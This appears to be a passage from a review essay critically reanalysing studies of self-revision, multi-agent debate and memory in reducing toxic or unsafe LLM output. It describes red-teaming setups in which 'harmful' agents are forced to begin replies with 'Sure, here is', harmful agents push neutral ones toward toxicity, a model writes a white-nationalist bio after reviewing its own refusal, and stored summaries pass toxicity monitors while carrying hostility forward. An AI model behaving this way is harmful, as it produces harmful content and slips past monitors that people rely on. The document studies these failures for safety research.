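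Some of the smaller improvements are also less certain than they look. Stav and colleagues mark DeepSeek's rise from 13.5% to 20.0% on expert questions as significant, but 30 of the 200 answers became right and 17 became wrong, which gives p = 0.058 on McNemar's test. Claude Haiku 4.5's improvement on open-ended reasoning questions, also marked significant, has a p-value of about 0.08. These marks would be consistent with a one-sided test, which halves the p-values by counting only improvements as evidence. A one-sided test is hard to justify when revision is known to make some answers worse.

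Revision can also make answers worse. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue 98.7% of the time when it had a chance to revise, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Detoxification loops that require a new version every time force the model to rewrite good answers as well as bad ones.

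For longer texts, the best evidence comes from *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. An answer passed only if it met every item on its checklist, which had about ten items on average. The model could revise its answer up to four times or stop early.

The table shows the share of answers that passed. With full feedback, the model learned which requirements its last answer had missed.

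| Model | First answer | After revision without feedback | After revision with full feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |

Across all models, revision without feedback changed the pass rate by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. Some models improved more in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

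Lee and colleagues then showed two models the full checklist without saying which items they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% and Llama 48.2%. When models were given half of the missing items, they fixed those but mostly failed to find the rest. The researchers conclude that models can revise well but struggle to identify what needs fixing. However, the checklist also contains information that was missing from the first prompt. The study doesn't include a comparison in which models see the checklist before writing a single answer, so it is unclear how much of the gain required revision.

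Detoxification is easier in this respect because the requirement that the text not be offensive is clear from the start, without a checklist. Swearing and direct insults are also easy to check for. This may be why revision helped GPT-3.5 with toxicity but not with facts. Detecting implied prejudice is more like the sarcasm task, where reviewing the answers made them slightly worse.

These are predictions, since neither *RefineBench* nor the 2026 task analysis measured toxicity. Researchers could test them by running the same loop on two sets of prompts, one that provokes swearing and one that provokes polite prejudice. People would have to rate the answers to the second set, because Perspective API would miss much of the prejudice before and after revision.

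## Several agents criticizing one answer

A model that can't find the faults in its own draft might still benefit from a second model's criticism. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same prompt, read each other's answers and revise their own. But three agents that debate for three rounds write nine answers, so a fair comparison gives a single agent the same amount of computation.

### Debating with a harmful partner

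Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) ran an early test of this idea on toxicity in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*. They took 100 opening messages from a collection of attempts to provoke Anthropic's models, such as a request for the meanest prank to play on someone. They instructed "harmless" agents to follow safety principles and gave "neutral" agents only the topic. They pushed "harmful" agents to comply, sometimes by making the reply begin with "Sure, here is".

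In a debate, two agents answered and then updated their answers twice, each time after reading the other's. An agent working alone reviewed its own answer twice. The follow-up requests could favour debate, because the lone agent was typically asked to verify and "reiterate" its answer, whereas the debaters had to provide an updated one.

The researchers scored the answers with two classifiers, Perspective API and a Llama 2 model they had trained to recognize offensive messages. The table shows mean toxicity scores before and after two rounds. "Uncensored Llama" is a chat model whose safety training has been largely undone by further training, and davinci is OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

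| Agent | Partner | Perspective API | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored Llama, harmful | None | 0.143 → 0.137 | 0.621 → 0.527 |
| Uncensored Llama, harmful | Harmful copy of itself | 0.141 → 0.117 | 0.619 → 0.519 |
| Uncensored Llama, harmful | Llama chat, harmless | 0.141 → 0.092 | 0.620 → 0.426 |
| Llama chat, harmless | Uncensored Llama, harmful | 0.078 → 0.081 | 0.279 → 0.358 |
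| GPT-3.5, harmful | None | 0.044 → 0.029 | 0.184 → 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5, harmless | Curie (a weaker model), harmful | 0.035 → 0.042 | 0.199 → 0.171 |
| Davinci, neutral | Davinci, harmful | 0.075 → 0.106 | 0.198 → 0.671 |
| Davinci, harmful | Davinci, neutral | 0.119 → 0.178 | 0.672 → 0.826 |

A harmless partner helped the harmful Llama agent much more than self-review did. But the partner's first answers had a mean score of 0.078, lower than the 0.092 that the harmful agent reached after two rounds. A user with access to both models would have got less toxic text by taking the safer model's first answer and skipping the debate. The same was true of every pair in the study that combined a safer agent with a more harmful one.

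A harmful agent can also influence a neutral one. The neutral davinci agent became far more toxic after reading a harmful agent's answers, and the harmful agent got worse too. Chern and colleagues report no significance tests, but chance can't explain the neutral agent's rise of 0.473 on the trained classifier. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the per-prompt differences can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.89. Even then, the standard error would be 0.089 and the t-statistic would be 0.473 / 0.089 = 5.3.

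The drop from 0.044 to 0.029 for GPT-3.5 is much less certain. It is a 34% reduction, but only 0.015 on the scale. With 100 prompts, it is significant at the 0.05 level only if the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences is below about 0.076. That is possible for scores this close to zero, but the paper doesn't report the standard deviation. On the trained classifier, the same answers improved by only 9%.

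Scores differed between runs even before any review or discussion. The harmless davinci agent started at 0.113 in the single-agent run, but at 0.068 and 0.063 in the run that paired it with a copy of itself, although the model, intention and set of prompts were nominally the same. Two rounds of self-review brought the lone agent down to 0.070, about where the paired agents started. The apparent benefit of self-review may therefore come from an unusually high starting score.

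### Two scorers that disagree

Chern and colleagues checked both classifiers on a dataset of conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. Perspective API reached an F1 score of 0.475 and their own classifier 0.746. F1 combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of flagged messages that really are offensive, and recall (R) is the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags. F1 is their harmonic mean:

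F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The harmonic mean is low if either measure is low, so a classifier can't get a high F1 just by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious cases.

The researchers set each threshold at the 60th percentile of the scores, so each classifier flagged about 40% of messages. If 40% of the messages were in fact offensive, precision, recall and F1 would all be equal, and Perspective API would catch 47.5% of the offensive messages. That is only slightly better than flagging messages at random, which would catch 40%.

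The comparison favours the trained classifier, because its training data came from the same dataset. The dataset's definition of an offensive message may also be broader than the rudeness that Perspective API measures. Still, many of the 100 test prompts ask for help with crimes, where rudeness is a poor measure of harm. In one published example, davinci first listed crimes to commit. After reading another agent's refusal, it gave a polite answer that still offered to help but advised the user to consider the consequences.

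The paper's two results tables, one for Llama models and one for GPT models, together have 19 rows with scores before and after two rounds. In 17 of them, the scores from both classifiers moved in the same direction. The two exceptions are a harmless davinci agent and the harmless GPT-3.5 agent above, and in both, the API score changed by less than 0.015. In three other rows, the API score rose by 0.003 or less while the other score rose by 0.05 to 0.09. Large changes mostly appeared in both scores, but when changes were small, whether a method seemed to help could depend on the choice of classifier.

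More prompts would not solve this problem, because the classifiers would still measure different things. With enough prompts, one classifier could show a significant improvement and the other a significant deterioration on the same texts.

Whether extra agents help, the main question here, also depends on which scorer is used. According to Perspective API, the harmful Llama agent improved more with a harmful copy of itself (to 0.117) than alone (to 0.137). With the trained classifier, the results were nearly the same (0.519 and 0.527), and the other copy in that debate ended at 0.532, slightly worse than the agent that worked alone.

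### A coordinator with two evaluators

Agents can also have separate jobs. Tahmasebi, Nikzad and colleagues, in *STARDTOX*, built a system around GPT-3.5 with four parts:

1. The generator writes a completion.
2. The bias evaluator obtains its toxicity score from Perspective API.
3. The performance evaluator, a language model acting as a judge, rates fluency, coherence and relevance.
4. The coordinator, a set of fixed rules, checks both results against thresholds, such as toxicity below 0.1 and fluency above 0.8. If the completion fails, the coordinator sends the feedback to the generator for another attempt.

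Without the performance evaluator, this is close to the CRITIC loop, in which a model rewrites its text after reading a toxicity score.

The researchers tested the system on two sets of 100 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a moderate set with toxicity scores of 0.5 to 0.6 and a harder set with scores of 0.8 to 1. They generated 25 completions per prompt and reported the mean toxicity score as a percentage, so 8.68% means a score of 0.0868.

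According to the abstract, the reduction is over 50% compared with other baselines. To check this, the table below compares the baselines with the lowest-scoring version, which had no performance evaluator and reached 4.85% on the moderate set and 8.68% on the harder one. Self-Debias is an older method that lowers the probability of words that become more likely when the model is prompted to be toxic. It was run on models of four sizes.

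| Baseline | Moderate set | Reduction | Harder set | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | 12.09% | 60% | 16.37% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5, fairness prompt | 7.44% | 35% | 14.13% | 39% |
| Self-Debias, standard | 8.45% | 43% | 9.80% | 11% |
| Self-Debias, medium | 9.43% | 49% | 12.02% | 28% |
| Self-Debias, large | 8.78% | 45% | 9.29% | 7% |
| Self-Debias, XL | 9.30% | 48% | 9.59% | 9% |

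Only one of the 12 comparisons exceeds 50%, and its baseline is GPT-3.5 with no detoxification. On the moderate set, asking for fairness in the prompt produced 64% of the full reduction without any extra agents. On the harder set it produced 29%, so the loop contributed more there.

The smallest difference is on the harder set, between 8.68% for STARDTOX and 9.29% for the large Self-Debias model. The paper reports no standard errors, but we can work out how consistent the results would have to be for this difference to be significant. Let σ be the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences. With 100 paired prompts, the standard error is σ / √100 = σ / 10, and significance at the 0.05 level requires a t-statistic of at least 1.98:

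0.61 / (σ / 10) ≥ 1.98, and so σ ≤ 6.1 / 1.98 = 3.1 percentage points

If the mean scores for different prompts have a standard deviation of 6 points under each method, the two sets of scores would need a correlation of at least 0.87 to meet this condition. That is unlikely, because Self-Debias needs access to a model's internal probabilities and so ran on a different model from GPT-3.5. The difference is probably not significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. The drop of 7.69 points from plain GPT-3.5 would be significant with any standard deviation up to 38 points.

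The different underlying models also make the comparison with Self-Debias hard to interpret. The paper doesn't give the toxicity of the Self-Debias models before treatment, so the table can't show which method removed more toxicity.

The performance evaluator did not have the intended effect. With it, toxicity on the harder set was 10.29%, higher than for three of the four Self-Debias models. Tahmasebi and colleagues argue that this agent preserves quality, but after two rounds, five of the six quality scores were higher without it. The sixth, fluency on the moderate set, was 92.3% with the evaluator and 92.1% without. These differences are small and may be due to chance, but they give no reason to add the agent.

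The study also lacks a resampling baseline. On the harder set, about 37% of completions needed a first rewrite and 23% a second, so the system wrote about 1.6 completions for each one it returned. Drawing a new completion whenever the API flagged one would also reduce the measured toxicity, using about the same amount of compute. The evaluation is circular, as it was for CRITIC.

### Debate against self-critique

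In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) tried harder to separate the effect of debate from that of computation. They measured unsafe answers instead of toxicity, using a classifier called LlamaGuard to label every answer as safe or unsafe. Their main test, HarmBench, contains direct requests for harmful content, and a second, CoSafe, contains harmful requests embedded in longer conversations.

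Three different small models debated for three rounds. In the simplest version, all three were peers. In another, GPT-4o-mini joined as a "Socratic" agent that asked the debaters probing questions but did not answer the request. The researchers also tested each model alone, having it either review its answer without guidance (self-revision) or check its answer against written safety rules (self-critique).

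The table shows the share of unsafe answers for two teams of models. For methods with several rounds, it counts answers from every round, including first answers that no other agent had yet influenced. The unsafe share among final answers alone is therefore usually lower.

| Method | HarmBench, team 1 | HarmBench, team 2 | CoSafe, team 1 | CoSafe, team 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 38.7% | 44.4% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
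| Self-revision | 32.9% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Self-critique with rules | 15.4% | 8.3% | 8.1% | 11.2% |
| Debate among peers | 28.8% | 34.7% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| Debate with Socratic agent | 21.0% | 28.9% | 4.5% | 5.8% |

On HarmBench, peer debate beat unguided self-revision by only 2 to 4 percentage points, and written rules helped much more. On CoSafe, however, both teams gave more unsafe answers with the same rules than with a single attempt, while debate reduced unsafe answers. Rules seem to work much better for openly harmful requests than for indirect ones.

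Asad and colleagues then compared debate with self-critique at nearly equal total output. Debaters wrote about 2,104 tokens per turn and self-critics about 1,351, so the researchers gave the self-critics extra rounds. Self-critique still did worse, and they concluded that debate is "not just a compute hack". With self-critique, the model Qwen needed up to nine revisions to approach the result of a three-round debate, and a small DeepSeek model stopped improving after the third round.

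This result is hard to reconcile with the table, where self-critique beats both forms of debate on HarmBench even without extra rounds. The likely explanation is that, in the paper's round-by-round comparison of the two methods, the debaters also had a long-term memory of lessons from earlier unsafe answers. Adding written lessons to the Socratic debate reduced unsafe answers to 15.2% for the first team and 6.4% for the second, close to the 15.4% and 8.3% for self-critique. A fair test of debate would give the same lessons to a model working alone.

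The researchers also compared debate with independent samples, using the second team. Each model answered every HarmBench request five times without seeing any other answer. On average, 42.7% of these answers were unsafe. Choosing a safe answer whenever there was one lowered the unsafe rate to 29.7%, the share of requests that had only unsafe answers. This is close to the 28.9% for Socratic debate and lower than the 34.7% for peer debate.

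Asad and colleagues consider the best-of-five baseline too optimistic because it succeeds if any one of the five answers is safe. But the baseline is realistic, since a system could run LlamaGuard on each answer and pick a safe one. The debate figures include the first round, though, and the final answers alone would probably compare more favourably with best-of-five.

If each answer had the same 42.7% chance of being unsafe, all five would be unsafe in only 0.427⁵, or 1.4%, of cases. In this experiment, all five were unsafe in 29.7% of cases, because the models fail repeatedly on the same requests. Resampling the same model does little for such requests, so they may need input from outside the model.

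The Socratic debate may depend on having GPT-4o-mini as the questioner, so the researchers also tested it with a small Llama model in that role. Between the first and third rounds, the share of unsafe answers fell from 34.2% to 9.4% for Gemma and from 41.6% to 14.9% for Qwen, but only from 66.8% to 57.9% for the DeepSeek model. A strong questioner is therefore not always essential. However, the researchers did not test whether the models would improve by revising their answers without any questions.

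The same limitation applies to a test with much larger models. In a peer debate among three models, unsafe answers fell from 5.5% to 0.5% for Grok-4, from 28.3% to 2.5% for DeepSeek R1, and from 9.0% to 1.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study doesn't report how much each model would have improved alone.

LlamaGuard's errors make the smaller differences uncertain. Compared with human labels on 315 debate answers, it had 87% accuracy, 90% precision, 94% recall and an F1 of 92%. These figures are consistent only if about 79% of the answers belonged to the class being counted. That class must be "safe", since most debate answers were safe, so the F1 measures how well LlamaGuard recognized safe answers. On this reading, about 66 of the 315 answers were unsafe, and LlamaGuard labeled about 26 of those (about 40%) as safe.

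### Debate as added computation

In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) treat debate as one way of using extra computation to answer a prompt. They allowed each method up to 16 answers per prompt. One agent could refine its answer 15 times, two agents could debate for eight rounds, four agents for four rounds, or eight agents for two. In mathematics, they also tested a majority vote among 16 independent answers, which usually did at least as well as debate, except on some very hard problems.

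The safety measure was the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Self-refinement with the small model Qwen2.5-3B raised this share, and debate between copies of the model raised it by less. In one case, the model refused to write a Twitter bio for a white nationalist, then wrote it after reviewing its refusal.

Unguided self-revision reduced unsafe answers in RedDebate, which seems to contradict Yang and colleagues' results, but the two studies used different models and prompts. Yang and colleagues asked the model to give feedback on its answer and update it, and deliberately didn't mention safety. If the first answer is a refusal, the easiest way to "improve" it may be to help the user. Adding a second agent with the same tendencies doesn't remove this problem. In two cases, all copies of the 3B model refused at first, but the debate still ended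 in a harmful answer.

Mixing models had the opposite effect. Teams of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models usually became about as safe as their safest member, and Qwen and Llama together became safer than either alone. Models often adopted another model's refusal. In one example, Llama listed tools for cutting down a stop sign, read Qwen's refusal and then refused too. Mixed teams did not have this advantage in mathematics, because the strongest model could already solve most of the problems the others could.

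The safety results come from very small samples. The mixed-model test had only 37 prompts, so a single changed answer moves the result by 2.7 percentage points. For a significant result, an exact McNemar test needs at least six changed answers, all in the same direction, which is a change of 16 points. The tests in English and Korean used 50 prompts each, so the smallest change that could be significant is 12 points. The study reports no significance tests for safety.

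The safety comparison also omits independent samples. The researchers excluded them because free-text answers can't be put to a majority vote. But in their debates, one of the agents already acted as a judge and chose the final answer, and the same judge could have chosen among 16 independent answers. Debate made the larger Qwen2.5-14B's answers safer, but the researchers attribute this mainly to the first round, in which the agents answer separately. That part of the benefit could be achieved without debate by generating several answers and choosing between them.

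### What the exchange itself contributes

*AMEND* (Wang, 2026) measured the effect of choosing among rewrites separately from the effect of revising further. The system uses one small model in three roles to rewrite toxic sentences. One role changes only the offensive words, another softens the tone and a third paraphrases the sentence. Three critics then rate each version's toxicity, meaning and fluency without knowing which role wrote it, and the system picks the best acceptable version. If the result is still toxic, the system can run up to two more rounds.

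The outcome measure multiplies three scores for each sentence: whether it avoids words on a toxic-word list, how many words it shares with a human rewrite, and a simple check of its form. On 100 sentences, choosing among the three roles scored 0.051 higher than the best single role (95% bootstrap interval 0.022 to 0.081). Further rounds added only 0.006 (interval −0.003 to 0.016).

The first gain doesn't prove that different roles help, because the system could choose from three rewrites while each single role produced only one. A fairer baseline would have been three rewrites from the same role, with the same critics choosing between them. The second result is also weak evidence about difficult sentences. Most runs stopped early because they had reached the toxicity target, so an average over all sentences would hide a benefit for the few that needed more work.

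Studies of reasoning provide the comparison that is missing here. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested 23 small models on mathematics and general knowledge. Three agents that debated for three rounds did better than a single answer on most tasks, but no better than a vote among nine independent answers:

| Task | Single answer | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
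| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic knowledge | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Teams of different models also scored 1.04 percentage points lower in debate than in a vote among independent answers from the same models. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports a similar problem for identical agents. On a set of hard knowledge questions, a Qwen model got 66.7% right when it corrected itself alone and 60.7% when it debated copies of itself.

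Comparisons at "equal computation" also need to specify which tokens they count. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, debaters and independent samplers wrote almost the same number of tokens. But debaters also had to read each other's answers in every round, so debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total as the vote. Matching only the written tokens, as RedDebate did, therefore favours debate.

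The evidence suggests that when copies of the same model debate, most of the benefit comes from having more answers to choose from. When the copies read each other's answers, a harmful answer can also spread. A different model can add something that extra computation can't, such as a refusal that the first model would rarely produce. But if one model is reliably safer, using its answer directly is simpler and led to less toxic text in the experiments by Chern and colleagues.

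Debate is easier to justify when no single model is the safest on every prompt, as with the Qwen and Llama pair. Even then, to show that the exchange matters, a study would have to compare debate with a setup in which the same two models write the same number of answers without reading each other's, and the same judge chooses among them. None of these studies made that comparison for toxicity.

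## Agents that remember toxic messages

In the debates above, a neutral agent became much more toxic after it read a harmful partner's answers. Memory can prolong this kind of influence. Rereading a long conversation takes a lot of compute, so many agents keep a short running summary and read that before each new message. If the summary preserves some of the hostility of an earlier insult, rewriting the agent's latest answer doesn't remove that hostility from the summary.

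An agent's stored summary of a toxic conversation can leave out the insults but still make later messages more toxic. A toxicity classifier rates such a summary as clean. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) call this problem memory laundering in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*. One of their examples is a summary reporting that "the discussion has become heated, with participants expressing strong disagreement".

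### One thread, two first replies

The researchers took 200 posts from a Reddit forum about US politics, leaving out any that Detoxify scored above 0.5. They ran a simulated discussion of each post twice:

1. The first agent replies to the post. Its instructions are to be hostile in one run and constructive in the other.
2. The model, GPT-4o-mini, adds the reply to a running summary of under 80 words.
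3. The next agent reads the summary and the message it is answering, then writes a reply. Its instructions are simply to act as an engaged user.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the thread is four levels deep.
5. Detoxify scores every message except the first agent's.

Both runs use the same random seed and settings, so the first agent's tone is the only planned difference. The average must exclude the first agent's messages because they would raise it even if no other agent reacted to them.

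The study uses three measures. The mean shift compares the later messages in the two runs. If μ(s) is their mean toxicity score for post s, then

Δμ(s) = μ_hostile(s) − μ_constructive(s)

and the reported figure is the average over all 200 posts.

The second measure covers only cases in which a monitor would have passed the summary. Let M be the summary an agent reads, v the message it writes next and τ the monitor's threshold. The sub-threshold propagation gap is

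SPG(τ) = E[tox(v) | tox(M) < τ, hostile] − E[tox(v) | tox(M) < τ, constructive]

where E stands for the average and tox for the toxicity score. A positive gap means that summaries rated as clean go together with more toxic messages after a hostile start.

The third measure is the 95th percentile, the score exceeded by only 5% of later messages in the hostile runs. It can reveal a small share of toxic messages that barely affects the mean, but it can also change abruptly. If 6 of 100 messages score 0.9 and the rest score zero, the mean is 0.054 and the 95th percentile is 0.9. If two of the six become harmless, the mean falls only to 0.036, but the 95th percentile drops to zero.

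### Clean summaries and hostile replies

Every summary scored below 0.5 for toxicity, with an average of 0.085 after a hostile start and 0.0007 after a constructive one. Yet the messages that followed averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one, a gap of 0.140. The mean shift was 0.168 (95% interval 0.120 to 0.226, Wilcoxon p = 3.75 × 10⁻⁸).

A rank test suits these data because the differences vary widely. Their standard deviation, inferred from the interval, is about 0.38, more than twice their mean. Many threads probably stayed polite while a few became very hostile, and using ranks limits the influence of the hostile ones. The test also assumes that the differences would be symmetrical around zero if tone had no effect. This assumption holds because the two runs of each post would then be interchangeable. With 200 posts, a t-test leads to the same conclusion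 (t is about 6.2).

However, the rank test doesn't measure the size of the effect. In a branching thread where agents read all earlier messages, the Wilcoxon p-value was below 0.001, but the interval for the mean shift ran from 0.013 to 0.220. The direction of the shift is almost certain, but its size is estimated imprecisely, since the upper limit is 17 times the lower one.

Wang and colleagues also report that at least 99% of summaries were clean at every threshold they tried, down to 0.03. This can't be right, because they report an average score of 0.085. If 99% of summaries scored below 0.03 and the rest below 0.5, the average would be at most 0.99 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.035. The result at 0.5 is unaffected, but a monitor with a lower threshold might catch more summaries than the paper suggests.

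### The summary or the message itself

The summary can't have caused the whole gap, because each agent also read the message it was answering, which for one agent was the original hostile message. Wang and colleagues therefore varied what the later agents could read.

| Later agents read | Mean shift | Gap with clean summaries | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.268 | – | 0.935 |
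| Previous message | 0.166 | – | 0.897 |
| Summary | 0.012 | 0.097 | 0.678 |
| Previous message and summary | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.931 |

Adding the summary to the previous message raised the mean shift by only 0.002. Most of the 0.168 shift therefore seems to come from reading toxic messages directly, and the evidence for laundering comes mainly from the agents that read only the summary.

Their figures are hard to reconcile. If 5% of the messages scored at least 0.678, those messages alone would bring the average to at least 0.034. With a mean shift of 0.012, the average after a constructive start would then have to be at least 0.022, about 20 times the level in the other experiments. Either one of the figures is wrong or they cover different sets of messages. Laundering may well occur, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

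The summary prompt also included an instruction to capture the tone of the discussion, so the model was following the prompt when it recorded hostility. It might pass on less hostility if it were instructed to summarize only the arguments.

### Cleaning before or after summarizing

The researchers then tested four remedies, each with a threshold of 0.5.

| Remedy | Mean shift | Gap with clean summaries | 95th percentile |
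|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.931 |
| Rewrite toxic summaries | 0.024 | 0.086 | 0.413 |
| Keep toxic messages out of the summary | 0.041 | 0.103 | 0.678 |
| Replace toxic messages before storing them | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 0.263 |
| Rewrite toxic messages before storing them | 0.007 | 0.0006 | 0.281 |

Rewriting finished summaries left a gap of 0.086, while rewriting messages before the model summarized them left a gap of 0.0006. Wang and colleagues conclude that a system should clean its messages before summarizing them.

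This is sensible advice, but the experiment doesn't show that the order matters. The summary remedy rewrites only summaries that score above 0.5, and no summary scored that high without a remedy. The remedy should therefore have changed almost nothing, yet the mean shift fell from 0.168 to 0.024. The runs probably differed in some other way. For example, the agents in the remedy runs may not have seen the previous message, since their results resemble those of the agents that read only the summary.

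Keeping toxic messages out of the summary also acts before summarizing, but it left a gap of 0.103. The two successful remedies cleaned the stored message itself, which later agents could read both directly and through the summary. The safest interpretation is that a toxic message has to be cleaned everywhere later agents might encounter it.

### What the final average hides

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and more remedies. The output filter replaces any message scoring above 0.5 with a neutral placeholder. Preference training adjusts the model to favour the calmer of two replies.

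| Remedy | Toxicity of final message | Mean shift | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.130 | 0.905 |
| Output filter | 0.020 | 0.061 | 0.651 |
| Preference training | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.780 |
| Rewrite messages | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.175 |
| Rewrite summaries | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.763 |
| Rewrite messages and summaries | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.137 |
| Both rewrites and preference training | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.103 |

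The output filter and the combined rewriting both bring the average toxicity of the last message down to 0.020, but the mean shift over the whole thread is more than five times as large with the filter. This difference of 0.050 is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the reported standard errors are 0.010 and 0.004. The 95th percentile is also much higher with the filter, at 0.651 compared with 0.137. An average over final messages leaves out the earlier ones, and an average of 0.020 could still mean that one in 50 final messages scores close to 1.

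The filter's 95th percentile of 0.651 presumably describes what the model wrote before the filter replaced it, since no message above 0.5 should survive the filter. Readers would not have seen those messages, but the model was still writing them, and any toxic message the classifier missed would have entered the conversation. The study gives no standard errors for the percentiles, which depend on a few dozen messages at most.

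The evidence for laundering is weaker in Llama. Without any remedy, the gap with clean summaries was 0.015 (standard error 0.008, p ≈ 0.06), so we can learn little from how much each remedy reduced it.

Both experiments used Detoxify to choose which text to clean and to score the results, the same circular evaluation that affected CRITIC. The paper itself calls for other classifiers and human judgments.

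### Personas and examples in simulated forums

Toxicity can also enter an agent's prompt through its persona, the description of the character it should play, or through examples of someone's writing. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) built agents to imitate 1,186 people who discussed the 2024 US election on X. Each agent replied to a post that the real person had answered. Some agents received only the person's political leaning, while others received the person's username, profile and 30 of their posts.

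About 5% of the human replies scored above 0.6 on Perspective API. Agents given only the political leaning rarely wrote anything toxic. Agents also given the examples were more toxic, and those using Google's models exceeded the human rate.

The researchers also ranked each reply's toxicity against the 30 examples. A reply drawn from the same distribution would be more toxic than all 30 about 3% of the time (1 in 31). Google's models often wrote replies more toxic than all 30, and most models' replies were usually more toxic than the typical example. This suggests that models exaggerate the hostility they are shown. But people may also be ruder when answering political posts than in their other writing, so the real replies should be ranked the same way for comparison.

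The result matters for refinement because the standard Self-Refine loop keeps every earlier draft in the prompt, where a toxic draft could act as an example, just like a toxic post. Running the loop with and without the old drafts would show whether it does.

In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated a technology forum on Voat, a former Reddit-like site. They used a model without the usual safety training and gave each agent a persona that included its age, interests, political leaning and tendency to be toxic. In a ten-day version, they separately tested neutral personas and personas without a political leaning. The table applies their percentage changes to the baseline.

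| Measure | Original personas | Neutral personas | No politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean toxicity score | 0.459 | 0.245 | 0.380 |
| Toxicity rate | 49.1% | 23.8% | 37.4% |
| 90th percentile | 0.932 | 0.832 | 0.905 |

Neutral personas cut the mean toxicity score by 46.7% but the 90th percentile by only 10.7%. Almost a quarter of the posts and comments still scored above 0.5, so the most toxic tenth remained very toxic. The 90th percentile falls sharply only once that share approaches 10%.

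Removing politics lowered the mean by 17.3%, but its 99% interval overlapped with the baseline's. As with the asterisks in the Self-Refine study, the overlap does not show that there was no effect. It also doesn't show that neutral personas work better than removing politics, which would require comparing the two directly. Both percentages come from a forum with only about eight posts and comments a day. The effects could be different in the main experiment, where the baseline was much less toxic.

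In the main experiment, the researchers compared 30 simulated months with 30 real ones. Mean toxicity was 0.143 in the simulation and 0.119 on Voat. These averages are fairly close, but simulated opening posts were almost four times as toxic as real ones (0.116 against 0.031), while simulated comments were less toxic (0.161 against 0.189). The simulated scores were also extremely skewed, with a median of 0.009 and a 95th percentile of 0.893.

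### Whether hostility spreads

In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 between the toxicity of a message and that of its replies. A shared topic could explain some of this correlation, because a post about abortion may attract hostile replies whatever its tone. Wang and colleagues' paired design avoids this problem by using the same post in both runs.

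Other simulations show less evidence of contagion. In the Voat experiment, agents had no memory and saw at most three earlier items in a thread. Deeper replies were not more toxic once the researchers accounted for comments being more toxic than opening posts. The Italian research institute FBK describes conversations between agents playing a guard and a prisoner. An abusive guard raised overall toxicity by 25% and a respectful one lowered it by 12%, but there was no evidence that the agents reacted to each other's conduct from one message to the next.

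Memory can also make agents less toxic. Fidone and colleagues ran each simulation with and without moderation. In the moderated version, an agent that wrote something toxic received a message from a moderator and remembered it. Messages that the moderator model adapted to each agent worked best, changing total toxicity by −9%, 0%, −8%, −11% and −11% in five simulations. Most of the reduction was among the agents' most toxic messages.

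The paper reports four of the five results as significant, but only one has a p-value below 0.05. Its test does not account for the pairing and treats messages as independent even though the agents read each other's posts. Treating each simulation as one observation avoids both problems and gives an average reduction of 8%, with a p-value of about 0.02.

Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, studied 32,000 agents with memories on the live platform Chirper.ai and found that 31% had posted something toxic at least once. Toxic posts could still have been rare, because the agents wrote about 219 posts each on average. If all were equally active and equally prone to toxicity, a rate of 0.17% per post would produce the 31%.

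Hashemi and Macy also asked 500 agents whether they would share one of their old toxic posts again. Half were first told to consider the harm the post might do, and that half was 43% less willing to share it (p < 0.05). The control group makes this test fairer than those in many refinement studies, but it measured the agents' stated willingness to share, and no agent rewrote anything.

*Form Without Function* (2026) classified 27.6% of posts and comments on Moltbook, another forum for agents, as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Ten of the forum's authors produced a fifth of this content, and toxic replies often appeared under harmless posts. Cleaning up what agents read would do little to stop authors who are toxic without provocation.

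### From simulations to deployed agents

A simulated discussion may differ from a real one in ways that affect toxicity. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) used real data to set up its agents, but the simulated toxicity patterns did not correlate significantly with the real ones. The threads in Wang and colleagues' main experiments were very short, and the agents had no tools or long-term memory.

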